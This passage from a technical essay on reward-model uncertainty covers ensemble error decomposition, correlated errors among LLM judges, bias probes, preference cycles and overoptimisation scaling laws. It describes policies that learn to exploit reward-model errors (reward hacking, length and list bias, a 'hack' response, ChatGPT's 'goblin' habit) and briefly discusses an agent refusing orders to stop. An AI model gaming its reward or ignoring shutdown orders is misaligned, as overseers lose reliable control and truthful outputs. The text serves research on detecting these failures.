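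A broader prior can help if it includes the right hypothesis, even with a small probability. If the agent in the example had given $U=-3$ a probability of just 1%, split the rest equally and kept the same model of the person, it would obey the third order to stop. But someone has to include that hypothesis, and a very broad prior makes the agent learn more slowly and ask more often. If the agent must also learn the person's biases, it needs more than their behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's biases from their values.

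Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) note in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that people sometimes give bad orders, so an agent that correctly infers what they want can do better than one that always obeys. They also analyse how performance degrades when the agent's model omits features the person cares about or misjudges how rational the person is, and how the agent could detect this. They favour a middle ground that errs on the side of obedience. In the example, five orders to stop in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 700 even under the agent's best hypothesis, which is a good reason to doubt the whole model class and obey. This check works only if the person's orders conflict with the model. A person who shares the agent's mistake, like the user who approves the hacked restaurant booking, won't order the agent to stop.

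Carey concludes instead that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions than a correct prior over rewards, such as the assumption that one small, verified module works as intended. Carey also describes difficulties with simple ways of building such a guarantee into an agent that learns values. The module would at least not depend on the width of the posterior, which is small whenever data are plentiful, whether or not any model in the class is right.

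## Which errors can an ensemble of reward models detect?

A developer can also estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models for the same task and looking at how much their scores differ. The members can differ in model class, architecture, starting language model or training data, so an ensemble might reveal structural error that a posterior over one model's parameters cannot. How much it reveals depends on which mistakes its members share.

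### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate these mistakes algebraically. In the simplest version of their model, member $j$ of an ensemble of $J$ reward models gives a response the score

$$\hat r_j(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + c(x,y) + u_j(x,y).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true quality, $c$ is the error that all members share (the common-mode error), and $u_j$ is the individual error of member $j$. A positive error means the model overrates the response. Both errors average to zero across the responses to a prompt, and the individual errors are independent of each other and of $c$.

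Preference data do not determine the absolute level of the reward, so each ensemble member may also add its own constant to every score for a given prompt. The developer has to remove these constants before comparing members, or they would look like disagreement.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one member's total error and $\rho$ the share of it that comes from $c$. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between the errors of any two members. Averaging the scores leaves $c$ as it is and divides the variance of the individual errors by $J$, so the variance of the average score's error is

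$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

More members bring this closer to $\rho\sigma^2$ but never below it.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. When the mean is subtracted from one member's score, $r^*$ and $c$ cancel and only individual errors remain. The expected disagreement is therefore

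$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}.$$

The two expressions add up to $\sigma^2$. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one that disagrees more has the more accurate average.

A convenient summary is the effective size, the number of fully independent members whose average would be just as accurate:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

| Members | Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
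|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.98 |

The table sets $\sigma^2 = 1$. With a correlation of 0.5, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number is equivalent to more than 2. The members of the ensemble with a correlation of 0.9 differ least in their predictions, so that ensemble looks the most certain, but its average is the least accurate of the four ensembles.

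### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

A developer might hope that some cleverer statistic than disagreement would expose $c$. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, and move it from the shared error into the true quality:

$$r^*_{\text{new}} = r^* + h, \qquad c_{\text{new}} = c - h.$$

Every member's score is then

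$$(r^* + h) + (c - h) + u_j = r^* + c + u_j = \hat r_j,$$

exactly as before. Anything computed from the scores alone, however complicated, is also unchanged. If all members score long answers 1 point higher, then long answers may really be 1 point better, or every member may overrate them by 1. The scores are the same in both cases, and adding members or prompts doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about values and biases has the same form, since it too moves something between two terms that the data show only in combination.

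The developer therefore needs some outside measurement of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. It could be a program that checks answers, or a stronger reward model kept out of the ensemble. If the anchor is noisy, its noise looks like error shared by the ensemble, because every member seems to underrate a response that the anchor overrates. For example, if four members and the anchor all have independent errors of variance 1, the members' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5. The developer would conclude that the ensemble is equivalent to 1.6 independent members, when it is equivalent to four.

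Two anchors solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. The developer measures each member's error against each anchor separately, then computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The anchors' noise cancels on average in this covariance. But good pairs of anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

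### Is individual error the same as parameter error?

An ensemble detects errors that are individual to its members and misses errors they share. This distinction differs from the one between parameter and structural error, so an ensemble can miss parameter error and detect some structural error.

The quadratic model of length from the earlier example shows how an ensemble can miss parameter error. If a developer fits five such models to the same 10,000 scores by least squares, all five are identical, so they show no disagreement at $l=3$ even though each is off by about 0.42. Fitting each model to a different random resample of the scores would produce most of the missing disagreement. Neural networks trained on one dataset differ because each starts training from different random values, but they all learn from the same accidental patterns in the labels.

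Combining model classes can expose structural error. The predictions of the straight line and the quadratic would differ by more than 6 points at $l=3$, where the line is badly wrong, whereas predictions in an ensemble made only of lines would hardly differ.

The line and the quadratic would still share any error in the scores themselves. Suppose the people who score the training responses overrate length, adding $0.5l$ to every score. With unlimited data the quadratic model would learn $2.5l - l^2$ and the line $1/6 + 1.5l$. At $l=1$ they would predict 1.5 and 1.67, so they would closely agree even though the true quality is 1.

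| | Differs between members | Common to all members |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | Effects of different data samples or random starting values | Accidents of a dataset that every member learns from |
| Structural error | Effects of different architectures, inputs or pretrained models | Judges' repeated mistakes, a wrong choice formula, an input that every member lacks |

Only errors in the middle column make the ensemble's members disagree. How much structural error an ensemble detects therefore depends on how its developer built it, and experiments with reward models have compared ensembles built in different ways.

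### Changing the seed, the data and the pretraining

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, usually one with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a randomly initialised last layer and a random half of the data, then trained the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. To test whether disagreement between members was useful, they used it to choose 4,096 comparisons to label from a pool of about 93,000. These comparisons did no better than randomly chosen ones, although they should have improved the models more if disagreement shows where the models need data.

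That result could have had other causes, such as a pool in which all pairs were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a more direct test. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so that they could compare disagreement with the actual error on each pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Because the "truth" was itself a learned reward model, this setting probably had less structural error than real preference data, yet disagreement was still a weak predictor of where the models were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that members fine-tuned from the same language model were too similar.

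*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported much better results. The five models in each ensemble used the same pretrained model and the same data, and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. A larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels and served as the ground truth. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random. Without this label noise, using an ensemble of 44-million-parameter models to select the best of up to 12,500 responses raised the gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With the noise, the improvement was up to about 75%.

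Averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but more cautious ways of combining them did. Ensembles of four and five members usually performed similarly. During reinforcement learning against the average score, disagreement between members rose roughly threefold without label noise and 2.5-fold with it, which showed that the policy was moving towards outputs whose scores were less certain.

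The setting suited an ensemble, though. Reversing labels at random creates parameter error, which can vary between training runs. Because the gold model defined the truth, its labels could not contain the systematic mistakes that human judges make. The main remaining source of structural error was the members' size, since they may have been too small to imitate the gold model fully.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

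All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. But when picking the best of 16 summaries or dialogue responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time, at every model size. The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, and reward models that shared a pretrained model tended to overrate the same responses.

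Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also worked better than those with only different fine-tuning seeds. In one test, the largest reward models selected summaries and a still larger one judged them. The selected summaries beat the reference policy's on 85.3% of prompts for an average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. These percentages may be too high because the judge was trained on the same preference data. A separate language model that had not seen those data also preferred the ensembles' choices, but its judgments showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

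Some failures occurred despite the varied pretraining:

- About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were in list format, whether judges had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning the share was roughly 50% for three of the members and for the ensemble.
- Summaries became about twice as long under the ensemble, although judges had preferred only slightly longer ones. The longest sequence that a summary had in common with its source also doubled.
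- When the reward measured factual consistency, every member and the ensemble led the policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation moves the policy into regions far from the training data, where all members of the ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong way. Using different pretraining seeds changes which features each model has available, but the models still share the same architecture, type of text and preference labels.

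### Do different model families make different mistakes?

A developer can also build each member on a different company's language model, and there is good evidence that this adds variety. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared public reward models by scoring every word in their vocabularies as a response. The scores reflected systematically different values in models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. These differences already existed in the pretrained models, and they reappeared when the researchers trained new reward models on both bases while controlling the source and amount of preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also found that they give slightly higher scores to responses written by their own base model or its relatives. When an ensemble's members have different bases, such biases make them disagree.

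Different model families still share much of their error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different developers. Better language models may therefore be better individual judges but add less to an ensemble.

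*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On 1,000 preference pairs from the original RewardBench, the type of task closest to reward modelling, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective size 1.99. The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of those pairs, while its best member was right on 95.5%.

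Mixing judges from different families helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective size to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation.

Some of this arises because difficult or ambiguous items can mislead everyone. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was only 2.67. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, assuming people are interchangeable.

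More elaborate ways of combining the votes could not make up for the judges' lack of independence. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even though one of these methods could use the correct answers to set the judges' weights.

Models also share errors in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared confident errors, but its comparison covered only 46 science questions.

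Correlation is also only half of the matter, because two judges can share an error by coincidence. If judge 1 accepts a false claim with probability $p_1$, judge 2 does so with probability $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both judges accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Improving both judges to a 15% error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

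Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how strongly models' errors correlate and how often two models both accept a false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families. They read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations with a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because two families contained only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the rate fell by about a percentage point with one probe and did not fall with the other. Individual pairs ranged from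 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

### How much does an ensemble help when the system searches for high scores?

These studies measure errors on fixed questions. Best-of-n is a harder test, because it looks for responses that the ensemble rates highly, including those it overrates. If $v$ is the variance of the average score's error and very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected error in the selected response's score is at most

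$$\sqrt{2v\ln n}.$$

For 32 responses, $\sigma^2=1$ and a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 2.63 for a single model, 2.08 for four models and 1.86 for an unlimited number. Adding models can remove the individual errors from this bound, but the shared error remains, and its effect grows as more responses are searched.

Afrin and Shihab first tested an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral. On responses from two small language models, the ensemble's effective size was 1.56 and 1.49, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5 between the members' errors if the members are equally accurate. They measured errors against a learned reward model based on Llama, whose own noise may have made the members' errors look more correlated than they were. When choosing among 32 candidates, the ensemble overrated its choice less than a single DeBERTa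 model did, by about a third for one language model and nearly half for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%.

A second audit, by Afrin and Shihab, measured quality by whether answers were correct. They tested all 31 ensembles that can be formed from five reward models, counting each single model as an ensemble of one. The task consisted of 320 school mathematics problems, each with up to 32 candidate answers from a language model with 360 million parameters. They used 120 problems to fit the combination rules, 80 to estimate error bounds and 120 for the final test.

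With 32 candidates, the full ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. It also overrated the selected answers less. No way of combining the five scores clearly beat the plain average:

| Rule | Correct answers selected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen before the test | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to model shared influences on the judges | 11 |
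| Plain average | 12 |
| Weights based on the covariance of errors | 13 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

A perfect selector would have found 44 correct answers, and even the best rules missed more than two-thirds of them. The top three rules beat the plain average by one problem.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify how much the search could be exploiting the ensemble's error. Their method estimates the variance of that error from pairs of answers to the same problem, adds a margin for sampling error, and uses the total to bound the selected answer's error. With 80 pairs, the margin was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. Every resulting bound equaled the largest error possible on the score scale, so the bounds were valid but uninformative. They estimate that a useful margin would require around 100,000 pairs.

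The audit is small in other respects. It covers one subject and one weak model, which solved about 3% of the problems per attempt and produced at least one correct answer to 41% of them. It is evidence that averaging helps modestly in that setting, but it doesn't test five reward models against a strong policy trained to exploit them.

### Does disagreement disappear in large models?

Larger networks may disagree less with each other without being correspondingly more accurate. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with an ensemble in which each member is the average prediction of a separate group of trained networks. As the groups grow, these averages all approach the same limit, so the disagreement between them vanishes even if the limit is wrong.

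Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, by averaging over many units that would make different predictions on their own. To see how this would affect an ensemble, suppose each unit's error has a shared component and an individual component, each with variance 1. An ensemble of four single-unit members would have an expected disagreement of 0.75, and its average prediction would have an error variance of 1.25. If each member averaged 16 units, the expected disagreement would fall by a factor of 16, to 0.047, making the ensemble look much more certain, but the error variance would fall only to 1.02.

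Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers into ensembles of different sizes and tested them on pictures of house numbers, which were absent from their training data. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them collapsed and slowly became worse at separating unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. In single networks trained to read handwritten digits, greater width also reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement became slightly better at picking out unfamiliar images. Disagreement fell for all images, but it fell proportionally more for familiar ones, or at least in a way that preserved their ranking. A developer who set an alarm threshold on a small model might therefore miss problems in a large one, though ranking inputs by disagreement could still be useful.

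Some of the lost disagreement can be recovered. Kirsch split large vision models into smaller sub-models and found that the sub-models disagreed more than the complete models' outputs suggested. This supports the idea of internal averaging but does not prove it, and the experiments did not include reward models.

The evidence from reward models is mixed on how scale affects ensembles. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement became a modestly better guide to error as their models grew to 1.3 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences between pretraining seeds persisted up to 3 billion parameters. Both studies used models that are small by 2026 standards. Kim and colleagues found that accurate language models share more wrong answers, which suggests that disagreement could reveal fewer errors as models improve. However, they studied separately developed models rather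 than copies with different seeds.

### What can reveal shared error besides labels?

The identification limit applies to scores without further assumptions, but sometimes an assumption follows from logic and needs no labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with their opposites. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the developer can count such cases without knowing which claim is false.

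Counting contradictions gives only a lower limit on the number of shared errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions accounted for 30–78% of the shared errors in written answers and 5–77% of those in verdicts read from activations, depending on the dataset. Training a judge to be consistent can make this test detect fewer errors, because the judge will contradict itself less often even if it makes just as many mistakes. To apply the test to reward models, a developer would need pairs of responses where they know only one can deserve a high score.

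Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims that both accepted by how likely they were to be errors. Within a dataset, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A detector that used only the better model's activations did just as well, and probes trained to recognise true claims reached 90%. The useful information therefore came from using labelled claims to interpret each model's activations more accurately, rather than from comparing the two models. On datasets absent from its training, the two-model detector's success rate fell to about 65%.

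## How does structural error show itself in practice?

An ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share. A developer who suspects structural error therefore needs other tests, such as adding data, training a larger model, comparing scores with checkable answers, or collecting fresh judgements of an optimised policy's outputs. Each test can produce a result that parameter error alone would be unlikely to cause, though each such result has other possible explanations.

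### Error that more data does not remove

Structural error makes a reward model's error level off as the training set grows, whereas parameter error alone would keep shrinking. The average squared error of the straight line fitted to answer lengths levels off at about 0.0056 on the training range and stays there until the developer adds a quadratic term. If enlarging the model class lowers the plateau, that suggests the smaller class could not match the truth.

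The comparison is harder to interpret with pretrained language models, because a larger model usually also learns more from each example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, every size did little better than chance, so the error curves were flat at first and fell only with more data. After that, the larger models generally improved faster. If switching to a larger model lowers error, the reduction may therefore be in parameter error. To tell whether structural error fell, a developer would have to estimate the error each size would reach with unlimited data.

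This sign also does not reveal biases that all the judges share. The held-out labels contain the same biases, so the measured error falls smoothly to the noise level.

### Errors that follow length, hedging or the user's opinion

Parameter error can produce patterns too. One dataset may happen to contain many good long answers, and a reward model fitted to it will overrate length. But a new dataset would be just as likely to make the model underrate length, and the bias would fade as data accumulated. A bias that keeps the same direction across datasets and models is harder to explain by chance in sampling.

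Researchers can measure such patterns without a judge by using questions with known answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models this way. Four were recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and three of those four shared a training pipeline. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

The test for length paired an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length (171 words on average), then with the same correct answer padded to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the unpadded answers but usually chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often once it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. The direction of the bias depends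 on the training data, much as the straight line's slope reversed when the range of lengths changed.

All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with this hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favored the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Within one family trained the same way, the rate was 43% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 24% for one with 8 billion, so greater capacity, or something that comes with it, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

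Scores also varied with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

When several models confidently agree and an outside check contradicts them, parameter error is again a poor explanation. A normally distributed error five times the size of its error bar should occur less than once in a million cases, and models trained on separate data should make different mistakes. By that standard, the shared preference for flat statements looks structural, and so do the errors that all nine of Kohli's judges made on the same 51 sentence pairs. But models that share training data can also share errors caused by chance features of that data, and error bars often understate even the parameter error. The outside check may also be wrong, which is unlikely if it is arithmetic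 but quite possible if it is a panel of people.

### Preferences that no score can fit

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of each choice equal a difference between two rewards. Going round a cycle of three responses, the differences cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley–Terry reward can fit choice rates exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry formula were right and the only problem were limited data, the estimated sum would lie within a few standard errors of zero.

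The judges who are split 60/40 over detailed and brief answers fail this test. Their log-odds sum to $0.307 + 0.307 - 0.391$, or about 0.22. This sum is more than six standard errors from zero with 10,000 comparisons of each pair, but only two with 1,000, so a developer with the smaller sample might dismiss it as noise.

The majority preferences of a group can form a cycle even when each labeller's ranking is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model of any form can represent such a cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score.

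Labels from language models have similar problems. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a requirement weaker than Bradley–Terry: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For every combination of model and dataset, the language models' choices violated this rule at the 1% significance level, even after controls for option order and prompt wording. This is a more serious failure than that of the 60/40 judges, who do not fit Bradley–Terry but would pass this test.

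A developer who finds preference cycles can use a model that compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one. Ranking 64 candidates this way takes 2,016 comparisons instead of 64 scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes splitting preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part.

Passing the test proves little. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits Bradley–Terry scores perfectly but can still reverse the ranking careful judges would give.

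### A gap that widens as the policy is optimised

Researchers have studied one sign more than the others: the reward model's score keeps rising during optimisation while the true reward stalls or falls. Some gap is inevitable with any noisy score, because picking the highest score favours responses with positive errors. But noise of the simplest kind cannot make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the score equals the true reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. With both centred on zero, the expected true reward at score $\hat x$ is

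$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward, however hard the system optimises. If the true reward starts to fall, the errors must therefore have some other form.

Observing the downturn required far more judgements than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, kept the rest for testing, and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model. They then used the gold score to measure what the optimisation had actually achieved.

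Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and set the gold score to zero at the start. The results fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

with different constants for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve is back at zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted runs with up to 60,000.

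$\beta$ fell roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ worked for every reward model size. With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, more data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the constants followed no simple formula.

The experiment doesn't justify attributing the effect of model size to structural error and the effect of data to parameter error. Larger models learn faster from the same labels, so size can reduce both kinds of error, and without a clean formula for the effect of data size, nobody could extrapolate to the best-in-class model. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If so, the curves depend on the total error, and little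 can be inferred from them about its source.

Parameter error alone can produce a downturn. If a developer fits the quadratic model of length to only 100 scores, the true curvature is −1, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7. Roughly 7% of such fits would curve upwards and reward ever longer answers, even though the model class contains the true function.

As in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, labels from a gold model leave out people's systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation. But the gold model's perfectly consistent choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which would need infinite gaps in reward to produce them. The small models all shared that error.

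*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length when they extrapolated, as expected from their limited capacity. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can reveal part of the widening gap between reward and quality. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues report in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n favours outputs on which reward models disagree.

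Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the role of data again. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the true improvement grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, a formula that explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

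They also prove an upper bound in a simplified model, where each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt:

$$\text{improvement} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part that depends on $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can at best pick the highest-reward relevant response among those, and the highest of $m$ normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average.

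The bound applies to every way of using the data, including fitting a model class that contains the truth, so limited data alone can make improvement flatten out. If $\log M$ limits improvement, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 25%, and another hundredfold increase adds about 17%. On most plots that would look like a structural plateau. The model assumes independent rewards, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. This makes it pessimistic in one respect, since real reward models generalise, but the formula still fitted the experiments well. The experiments could not check for preference cycles because each response appeared in only one pair.

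### How optimisation amplifies a spurious reward

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple account of how a reward model that looks good can lead a policy astray. Write the learned reward as a mixture of true quality $q$ and a spurious feature $s$, which the preference data reward but which has no value in use:

$$r = a\,q + (1-a)\,s.$$

In the exact solution to the penalised training objective, the factor $e^{r/\tau}$ then splits in two:

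$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{a q/\tau}\; e^{(1-a)s/\tau}.$$

Lowering $\tau$ strengthens both factors. The effect on quality depends on which responses have high $s$ but low $q$, even if they are rare at first.

Gans's example, which the paper calls a two-point example, has three possible responses and $a = 0.6$:

| Response | Initial probability | True quality $q$ | Spurious feature $s$ | Learned reward $r$ |
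|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward is positively correlated with quality under the reference policy. If a developer tested it on random pairs of different responses, it would pick the better one 92% of the time, because the hack seldom appears. Yet the hack has the highest reward by a margin of 0.02. Working out the optimised policy for several penalty strengths gives:

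| Penalty strength $\tau$ | Probability of the hack | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first the policy mainly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. Once the mediocre responses are gone, it can raise the score only by replacing good responses with the hack. The learned reward rises throughout, but quality drops below its starting point when $\tau$ falls below about 0.008. The decomposition does not identify the source of $s$, which could be a lasting bias in the judges or chance variation in a small dataset.

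The same process occurred in ChatGPT, which began to overuse the word "goblin". According to OpenAI, use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and no drop in evaluation scores or unusual training metric pointed to the cause. OpenAI first investigated after users complained about the model's manner. It later found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it examined that personality's reward signal. By then the habit had spread to responses outside the personality, where the signal did not apply.

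### Looking for biases directly

Developers can look for a bias before a policy exploits it. The most direct way is to change one feature of a response, keep the rest the same, and score it again. If the reward changes and no change in quality justifies it, that is evidence of a bias.

Knowing which features to change is difficult. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to suggest features that might raise the reward, based on sampled responses and their scores. Another language model rewrote responses to add or remove each feature with as few other changes as possible. The search kept features that raised the reward model's score but made responses worse according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then generated variations on those features and repeated the process.

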